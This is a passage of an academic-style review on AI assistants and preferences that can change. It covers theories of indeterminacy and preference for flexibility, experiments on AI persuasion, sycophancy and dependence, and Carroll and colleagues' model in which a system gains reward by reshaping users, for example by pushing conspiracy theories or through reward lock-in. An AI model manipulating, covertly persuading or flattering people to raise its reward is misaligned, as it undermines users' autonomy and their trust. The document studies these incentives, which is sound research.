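Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, follows the philosopher John Broome in treating such cases as indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles them. His example is someone deciding whether to give a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity, when nothing fixes how much art for poor children would justify one more night of someone sleeping rough. Chang denies that hard choices are indeterminate. She thinks the options stand in a definite relation, which she calls being on a par. Williams,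 in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, accepts her description of what hard choices are like but argues that choices under indeterminacy have the same features.

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, distinguishes what is indeterminate from what nobody can find out. There may be facts about the inside of a black hole that no one could discover, but he finds it incredible that there is a similarly hidden fact about whether a moderately wealthy man counts as rich. He notes that it is tempting to think the same about whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better. It would be misguided even to speculate about the answer to such a question.

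Field represents this attitude by letting the credences in a statement and its negation add up to less than 1. The remainder is the credence that the matter is indeterminate. Suppose the assistant is 30% sure that painting is definitely better for Mara, 20% sure that it definitely isn't, and 50% sure that there is no fact about it. Its credence is then 0.3 in "painting is better" and 0.2 in the negation, but still 1 in "either painting is better or it isn't". Under ordinary probability, the assistant would have to divide the remaining 0.5 between the two answers, as if one of them were true and it didn't know which.

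If the assistant becomes certain that there is no fact, both credences fall to 0, as they did for the sea battle. Williams finds this less objectionable for borderline cases, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald, because there are no known chances for the credences to match and no obvious bets to explain. But Mara's assistant has to act, and if it multiplies payoffs by these credences, both projects get a value of 0. It should then prefer to give her a calendar that she would definitely value at 1.

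### Acting without weights

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops an alternative in which a person has a set of credences. His example, taken from Peter van Inwagen, is a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha walks in, Omega walks out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Beforehand, a broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha gives up the money for a last party. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself.

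| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving and otherwise destroyed him, he could average the payoffs in each row. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, the payoffs are the same but he has no weights for the columns. Williams calls each acceptable way of settling whether he survives a sharpening. Alpha should be certain that he is Omega on one sharpening and certain that he isn't on the other.

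A rule called Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. If someone wiped Alpha's memory and repeated the offer many times, he would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse.

This handles Mara's free studio better than averaging does. Suppose again that politics is worth 10 to her and painting is worth either 12 or 8, but now because two exchange rates between beauty and public service are acceptable. The studio raises painting to 13 or 9. Painting is still best at the first rate and politics at the second, so both remain permissible, as Chang thinks they should. The earlier assistant had the same list of reward functions but also a prior over them, so it let the studio break the tie.

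But Caprice works less well for compromises. Suppose that painting is worth 10 and politics 0 on one sharpening, and the reverse on the other. A mixed plan, with a morning class and an evening committee, is worth 7 on both. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 in the painting column would choose the mixed plan, since its expected value is 7 and painting's is only 6. Caprice forbids the mixed plan because it isn't best on either sharpening. Williams describes his own account as anti-compromise. Much of the appeal of objective uncertainty is that it leads machines to hedge, as when the robot in the office-supplies game makes a mixed batch, and a machine that followed Caprice would often not hedge.

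Caprice can also go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose again that painting is worth 12 at the first exchange rate and 8 at the second, and that Mara has a place in the class with the free studio. Caprice permits the assistant to swap this place for a council nomination, because 10 beats 9 at the second rate, and then to swap the nomination for a place in the class without the studio, because 12 beats 10 at the first rate. After both swaps, Mara has lost the studio and is worse off by 1 at both rates.

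To prevent this, Williams proposes that agents facing indeterminacy have to settle the question one way and stick to that answer later, although nothing made it the right one. His 2017 survey compares this with the advice that other theories of indeterminacy give. Suppose one of those theories is right about "painting is better for Mara", and the agent knows all the other facts.

| What indeterminacy is | Credence in the statement and in its negation | What to do |
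|---|---|---|
| A fact that nobody can know | Intermediate, adding up to 1 | Maximise expected value |
| The statement is neither true nor false | 0 and 0 | Either project, since it isn't true that either is wrong |
| The statement is both true and false | 1 and 1 | Either project, since it is true that each is permissible |
| The statement is true to some degree | Equal to the degrees of truth, such as 0.6 and 0.4 | The project that is permissible to the highest degree |
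| Different sharpenings give different answers, and it is indeterminate which is correct | Indeterminate until the agent makes a judgment | Either project, but make up your mind and stick to it |

Williams tests these theories on someone who has promised a bowerbird something blue and can bring it either a blue spoon or a greenish-bluish fork. She should obviously bring the spoon. The theories on which the statement that the fork is blue is neither true nor false, or both, also permit the fork, because bringing it isn't definitely wrong. The theory that truth comes in degrees favours the spoon. The theory on which she makes up her own mind technically permits both, but Williams adds that a good agent would choose the spoon because it is the only reliable way to keep the promise.

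He doesn't settle on one theory, but an engineer would have to. The choice matters because only the first row of the table lets a machine keep its usual mathematics. If the machine decides for Mara, it fixes an exchange rate between her values and then applies it consistently. Her values permit that rate but give no reason to prefer it to another. Spizzirri raises this problem for systems that keep several objectives separate. To act, they still have to choose one policy, whether by a hidden weighting, by an arbitrary choice or by asking a person every time, which would be impractical on a large scale. Spizzirri concludes that the specification should stay open to revision.

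### Keeping both options open

Economists can study a person's future tastes without requiring her to have any preference between the options today. They start from her choices between menus, sets of options from which she will pick one later. Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner, so she prefers to keep both available. Tjalling Koopmans discussed this kind of flexibility in 1964, and Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out when it can be represented as uncertainty about future tastes.

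Kreps assumes that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and allows two menus combined to be strictly better than either one. He also needs a condition that says, roughly, that if an extra option adds nothing to a menu, it still adds nothing after the menu grows. A person whose choices meet these conditions behaves as if she gave each menu M the value

V(M) = Σ_s p(s) max_{x in M} u_s(x)

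Here s is a taste she might have later, p(s) is its probability, and u_s(x) is how good option x would be by that taste. For each taste, she finds the value of the best item on the menu, then she averages these values, weighted by the probability of each taste.

Suppose Mara has a 0.6 chance of developing a taste by which painting is worth 10 and politics 0, and a 0.4 chance of developing the opposite taste. A menu with only painting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and one with only politics is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. A menu with both is worth 10, because she gets 10 whichever taste she develops. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4 to keep both options open rather than settle for painting now.

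Different lists of future tastes can fit the same choices in Kreps's set-up. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini largely removed this ambiguity by studying menus of lotteries. The number of tastes on the list then measures how uncertain the person is. They also covered people who sometimes want a smaller menu, such as someone who would rather not have cigarettes in the house. A 2007 correction, written with Todd Sarver, showed that two of the original conditions were too weak and replaced them with stronger ones.

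The probabilities are harder to identify. If Mara has a 0.5 chance of each taste, but painting is worth 12 under the first and politics 8 under the second, the three menus are again worth 6, 4 and 10. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) explains that the standard representations can't separate what a person's tastes might be from how likely she thinks they are. Sadowski separates them by letting her choice of menu depend on observable circumstances. Ahn and Sarver use what people later pick from the menus, so if people in Mara's position choose painting 60% of the time, this is evidence for 0.6 over 0.5.

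The numbers can also fit someone who uses no probabilities. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that anyone who never minds having options added to a menu can be represented as an extreme pessimist about her future tastes. For example, suppose Mara might come to value painting at 6 and politics at 10, or painting at 10 and politics at 4. If she always expects the worse taste for whatever menu she has, painting alone is worth 6, politics alone is worth 4, and both together are worth 10.

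*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) notes that economists also explain flexibility by people's expectation that they will learn some fact before choosing. Mara might want to keep painting open because she is waiting to hear whether her wrist will heal, not because she expects to develop a new taste. An assistant that saw only her choice of menus couldn't tell whether she was about to form a preference or already had one and lacked the medical information to act on it.

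### When the menu changes the taste

In Kreps's formula, p(s) is the same for every menu. This is reasonable for dinner, since booking a restaurant that serves only steak probably won't make anyone want steak. It is much less reasonable for Mara, who may come to love whichever project she spends the winter on.

Suppose that keeping both projects open reduces the value of the outcome by 2, through fees and wasted evenings. With fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the assistant should still keep both open, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than the 6 from painting alone. Now suppose the learning is riggable, so that if the assistant commits her to one project, she has a 0.9 chance of developing the taste for it. Painting alone and politics alone are then worth 9 each, while keeping both open is still worth 8. The assistant should close off one project, and by this calculation it doesn't matter which.

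The assistant can still have sound probabilities. It can be 90% sure that Mara will want painting if it books only the class, and 90% sure that she will want politics if it arranges only the council work. An admiral deciding whether to sail is in a similar position, because the chance of a sea battle depends on his orders. But he already has aims by which to judge a battle, and they needn't change with his orders, whereas the assistant was supposed to get its aims from the taste that Mara ends up with. One of its scores of 9 measures how well painting would satisfy her if she had come to want painting, and the other measures how well politics would satisfy her if she had come to want politics. The assistant can't work out from its forecasts, however accurate, which of these tastes Mara should come to have.

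## Evidence that asking and assisting change what people want

Mara's assistant has this problem only if the way it asks and helps affects what she comes to want. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1950s, and in the last few years researchers have run similar ones with AI systems. Many of the psychologists concluded that people often have constructed preferences, formed when they are asked or have to choose rather than retrieved from memory.

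### Preferences that depend on the question

In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 73% of the students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Only 17% ever chose the long shot and then set a higher price on the safe bet.

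A single reward function can't produce this pattern, because it would have to rank the safe bet both above and below the long shot. Random mistakes can't explain it either, since they would go in both directions about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted the result because they thought people choosing between bets look mainly at the chance of winning, while people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They paid students according to their answers and found that the reversals were just as common.

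So an assistant that asked Mara to price each project might learn the opposite of what it would learn by asking her to choose. But she could still have a settled preference that one of the questions distorts. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. If that is all that happens, a better bridging law would solve the problem by correcting for the overpricing.

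*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, describes a case where it's harder to say what the assistant should correct for. In one experiment, 55 business students treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and said whether they would pay it for each of six products. They then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one, so any one student's prices would have looked sensible on their own.

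Trying the product first didn't remove the effect. In another of their experiments, 132 students heard 30 seconds of an unpleasant noise. The researchers asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. The first group then demanded about 40 cents on average, and the second about 60 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises. The size of such effects is uncertain, though. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

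### Preferences that follow a choice

People also defend choices they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of these trials. The detection rate was no more than 26% even after including people who said later that they had suspected something. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had.

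The same group found this choice blindness in more serious matters. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people filled in a survey on moral issues that secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. When they read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed position as their own. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that such false feedback could shift people's stated political attitudes, and that the shift was still present a week later. If Mara's assistant wrongly recorded that she had leaned towards politics, and she then explained to it why she had, she might begin to lean that way.

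An accurate record can have a similar effect, because people tend to like things more after choosing them. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Jack Brehm (1956) had 225 women rate household products, choose one of two as a gift, and then rate them all again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, particularly when their first ratings of the two had been close.

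For half a century, many psychologists took such results to show that choosing changes preferences. Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same results would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Mara rates two prints 6 out of 10, but an accurate rating would be 7 for one and 5 for the other. She will choose the one she likes more. If her second ratings are more accurate, the chosen print rises to 7 and the rejected one falls to 5. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed.

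Researchers can test for this by having a comparison group rate everything twice before choosing. If that group's ratings spread apart, the choice can't be the cause. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman et al., 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, smaller than the older experiments had suggested but still real. A standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically lie from the average, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Sharot and colleagues found in 2012 that choosing between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings of them two and a half to three years later.

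According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), choices change preferences mostly when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Mara's are both, so an assistant that asks her to pick a project just to find out which she prefers may give her a slight preference for whichever she picks.

### Whether practice uncovers something stable

Charles Plott, who had tried to eliminate the reversals in 1979, proposed in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar. As they repeat it, see the results and have something to gain by getting it right, their answers come to reflect what they really want.

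Some experiments support him. Cox and Grether found in 1996 that when people bid for bets in repeated auctions, the typical preference reversals had largely disappeared after five rounds. Plott and Zeiler (2005) studied the finding that people demand more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. The difference disappeared when participants first had training and paid practice.

But answers can become consistent without becoming more accurate. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the price they had just seen. Ariely and colleagues also had groups of students bid against each other for payment to listen to the noise. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started from the higher anchor stayed higher. If the students had been discovering what the noise was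 worth to them, the bids of different groups should have converged too.

Plott's hypothesis would be a reason to give Mara the same trial sessions as under the assistive bandit model. The sessions are a good idea even if Plott is wrong, but then the assistant couldn't assume that the preference she ends up with existed before the first session.

Plott has better support from research on broad values, such as security, achievement and concern for others. Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire measures these by asking how much people resemble someone who holds each value. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Kanwal and Tran describe gradual changes over a person's life, as well as changes between generations, which researchers link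 to how secure people were when young.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites a review of 25 experiments in which deliberate attempts to change people's values had small to medium effects on the priorities they reported. It also cites a 30-minute exercise whose effects researchers could still detect after four weeks. So the usual stability of people's values doesn't prove that those values resist influence. Most people's circumstances don't change much from one year to the next, and their values might be less stable if they started discussing every important decision with the same machine.

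### AI and political opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on this with a modern language model. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey straight afterwards. Some may simply have wanted their survey answers to agree with what they had just written.

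Later experiments let people argue with the model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) again measured stated opinions. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after a short conversation in which the model tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved people 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than reading a message it had written. This was 41% more, which implies that the conversation moved them about 10 points.

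Persuasion can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour, measured through actions such as donating a bonus payment or doing a tedious clicking task to raise money. These were single actions within an experiment, and people can act once for a cause without caring about it for long.

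In all these studies, people talked about politics because researchers had asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people aren't asked. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

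Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted stated opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these would have been changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The main difficulty was finding occasions to bring up the policy. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the chatbot did raise the policy, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

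Exposure doesn't fully explain the effect, because users whose earlier chats offered more openings for arguments heard more than twice as many but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the quiet arguments were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much in a month as in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment, it would fall to about 0.14, still four times the quiet campaign's effect.

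These results are reassuring about a company that wants to slip one policy into chats about recipes, but less so about Mara, who has already asked her assistant for help with the question on which it might influence her. The assistant can also book the art class, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI system can change people's opinions by arranging what they experience.

### Moral judgments and broader values

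Several experiments in 2026 covered subjects other than politics. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. After reading a model's counterargument, 32% reversed their judgment in one version and 37% in the other. The study did not test human counterarguments, so a person might have persuaded just as many.

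Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used 20 dilemmas about harming some people for the sake of others. In half of them, the resulting good outweighs the harm, and in the other half it doesn't. Comparing a person's answers in the two halves gives separate estimates of how much they care about moral rules and about overall results. The 124 participants first answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with a chatbot that reasoned either from rules or from results. Each group moved towards its chatbot's way of reasoning.

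The participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered 20 verdicts without adopting a new principle. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives some evidence that the effect was broader. After talking to the rule-based chatbot, people cared more about rules, and those who cared more about rules were less willing to vote for any of 11 new policies on issues such as vaccination and gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues infer that the chatbot changed people's views of the policies by making them care more about rules. But they measured both attitudes after the conversation, and people who care about rules may dislike new policies for other reasons.

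*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim but has weaker evidence for it. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They then talked for five minutes to a chatbot that tried to lower any rating above 5 on the nine-point scale and raise any rating below 5. For other acts, they talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. The persuasive chatbot moved the ratings in the intended direction, and participants found it no more or less convincing than the neutral one.

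Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so drift could be mistaken for persuasion. Teng and colleagues found no drift in the neutral condition over five minutes, so the immediate effect looks genuine. Over the next two weeks, however, the neutral ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, so some of the apparent lasting persuasion could be drift. Their title also overstates what they measured, because rating a manager's favouritism half a point lower is a much smaller change than a change in moral values.

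Rahman and colleagues came closest to measuring values themselves. They gave 200 American adults three real requests for advice in turn, including one from a man deciding whether to take a better job in another city when his partner wanted to stay. For the second request, three quarters of the participants discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers had told the models to help people think and not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed text written by an AI. After writing each piece of advice, everyone answered part of Schwartz's questionnaire.

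The people who had talked to a model moved towards values that serve personal interests, such as achievement. All three models caused this shift, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the fixed text. Participants rated values in general a little higher, with the largest increase for their own success, and did not care noticeably less about other people.

The follow-up results of these studies, together with an earlier test in which Velez and colleagues' chatbot praised social media, are as follows.

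| Study | What people reported | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Agreement with political statements | About 10 points out of 100 | 36–42% of the effect left after a month |
| Velez and colleagues, social media test | Views on social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Judgments of 20 dilemmas | Groups 0.90 apart on rules and 0.98 on results (standard deviations) | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
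| Teng and colleagues, high ratings | How immoral an act is, out of 9 | 0.50 lower | 0.67 lower after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priority of personal over social values, on a six-point scale | 0.31–0.43 higher | No clear difference at the next task, in the same session |

Chatbots can clearly change stated opinions for several weeks, and there is some evidence that they can change moral judgments for two weeks. There is no direct evidence here that they change broad values for longer than one sitting, and the only study that measured such values found that the change disappeared within minutes. But none of these experiments followed people for a year, so they can't rule out a slow change in someone who talks to an assistant every day.

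A brief change in a person's values can also have lasting results. Rahman and colleagues note that the values on a person's mind when she chooses are the best predictors of her choice. If a ten-minute talk with an assistant shifts Mara's priorities and she then commits to a year on the council, she is still committed after her priorities return to normal by lunchtime.

### Coming to prefer the machine

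One thing people may come to want through using AI is more AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed 981 people who had talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers told one group to discuss personal matters and another to discuss impersonal ones, and let a third choose. The share of people who said they would choose AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (They could choose both.)

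The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the group that discussed personal matters but hardly changed in the group that discussed impersonal ones. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so this difference is good evidence that the conversations caused the increase. However, the analysis covered fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and the researchers asked what people would prefer, not whom they actually turned to.

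Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which they asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them one at random. After five minutes with the AI, 70.1% said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

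These people may have wanted a sympathetic listener all along and discovered that the AI was a better one than they thought. After talking to it, they rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. They would then be like the person in the assistive bandit model, who learns what she likes by sampling. Shi and colleagues' data can't distinguish this kind of learning from a change in what people want from a listener. A useful experiment would give people accurate information about the AI's support without letting them talk to it, and measure how much of the change still occurred.

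Other features of a chatbot may strengthen the attraction. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask models for advice every day for five days. Those whose model used their past conversations or survey answers differed afterwards in their attitudes and behaviour when seeking advice and sharing information. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right than those who used a less flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, and more willing to use the chatbot again. These results cover one belief and two intentions, measured soon after the conversation.

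### Handing over the judgment

Experiments can show what a chatbot can do to people, but not how often it happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, partly to find users who left moral judgments to the machine. Severe cases, such as a user who says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a chatbot, that would mean 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily.

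A person can ask a machine for a moral judgment without adopting it, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, they found evidence that someone had acted against her own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written, which she regretted because it didn't sound like her. They found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgment that was not her own.

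This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, and they point out that people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. Someone whose values had really changed would also have nothing to regret. If Mara had come to love painting by winter, she would thank her assistant, and a classifier for regret would not flag the conversation. The researchers' standard, whether a judgment is authentic to the user's values, is also unclear in her case, because three weeks into her retirement she may have no values that settle the matter.

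Anthropic has also studied how people ask its AI, Claude, for personal guidance, using about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Willison (2026) quotes results showing that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance. These figures measure Claude's behavior and don't show whether it changed what users believed or wanted.

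Claude flattered people most on subjects where they may be least sure what they want. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. That risk was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got a thumbs-up more often than average, so training a machine on approval could lead it to produce more of them.

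## What happens when the machine's actions change the objective

A machine that earns reward for approval can gain by changing what people approve of. An assistance game can't represent this, because θ is fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which θ can change. In its opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food, and it's unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. Now suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice may end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

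### A reward function that can move

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP in the paper) has these parts:

- S, a set of states of the world;
- Θ, a set of reward parameters, one for each reward function the person could come to have;
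- A, the machine's possible actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter together, given the present ones and the machine's action;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward functions, one for each θ.

Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's cognitive state, because moods, beliefs and biases affect how people rate things as much as preferences do. Informally, they take someone's reward function to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from her today. They leave open which changes in the reward function are important. For example, a man who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but few people would say his values have changed.

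In this model, each reward function can score every step, including steps that happen while the person has a different reward function. People often make such judgments. For example, a woman who gives a friend her car keys before a party has a view, while sober, about what the friend should do when she is drunk and wants them back.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward as measured by R_θ alone. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach, it is the natural choice. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which reward functions count.

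### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook. The paper's appendix describes a second example with identical numbers, which gives these payoffs for each step:

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
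|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary outlook | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Never showing Bob the conspiracy theories is the best policy by his ordinary outlook, even if he somehow becomes a conspiracy theorist, while always showing them is best by his conspiracy-theorist outlook. No policy is best by both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One way to resolve this is to score each step by the outlook Bob has at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over two steps, showing him the theories both times scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, showing them scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30. Influencing Bob therefore gives the higher total when there are at least three steps, and over H steps it beats doing nothing by 90H − 200. One table in the appendix puts the switch at two steps, which doesn't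 match these rewards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because their reward is usually what a user clicks on or watches at that moment.

Bob's higher real-time reward as a conspiracy theorist means he is better off only if 100 points by one outlook are worth the same as 100 points by another, and Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. They also give a case where a person objects to the influence both before and after it. By her original reward function, doing nothing scores 5 and influencing her scores 0. By her new one, the scores are 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises real-time reward therefore influences her, even though she would object by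 either reward function.

The defender could still reply that the influence makes everything in her life seem better, as a cure for depression might. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a possible reading of the example, but they would respect her autonomy because she prefers inaction under both reward functions.

### Why the starting preferences are not a safe anchor

Scoring everything by the reward function the person has at the start can trap the person in it, even though it gives the machine no reason to instill preferences that are easier to satisfy. If Bob starts with his ordinary outlook, the machine leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his preferences, it keeps showing him the theories. If he drifts back to his ordinary outlook by chance, it converts him again, although he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking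 him again from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask to stay that way.

They suggest that the same thing could happen with a therapy chatbot. If it learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Optimizing this objective can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. His initial reward function favors this, so the assistant does it. Once Derek is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. Even a score of −10,000 would make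 no difference, because the assistant evaluates every step by his initial reward function.

Another example is a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so he drinks the two he originally wanted. This scores a perfect 0 under his original reward function but −5 under the one he has now that he is more anxious.

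Basing the objective on what Mara valued on Monday solves only part of the problem. The assistant can no longer rig its learning, but it may still have good reason to change Mara if that would make her more likely to do what she had wanted on Monday.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game in which both problems arise. The player comes to enjoy whichever job she does more often. At first she enjoys only delivering finished dishes. Each dish needs three onions, so a player who enjoys handling onions can earn more reward. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block her way to the plates until she gives up and starts carrying onions. But if it goes by her initial tastes, it has a reason to keep her away from the onions in case she starts to like handling them, even when moving one would raise the team's score.

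### How far ahead the machine plans

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed if the machine had done nothing. A policy influences her if it changes the probability of any sequence of reward functions from that baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences her. These definitions include side effects, so the machine needn't intend the influence or even represent it.

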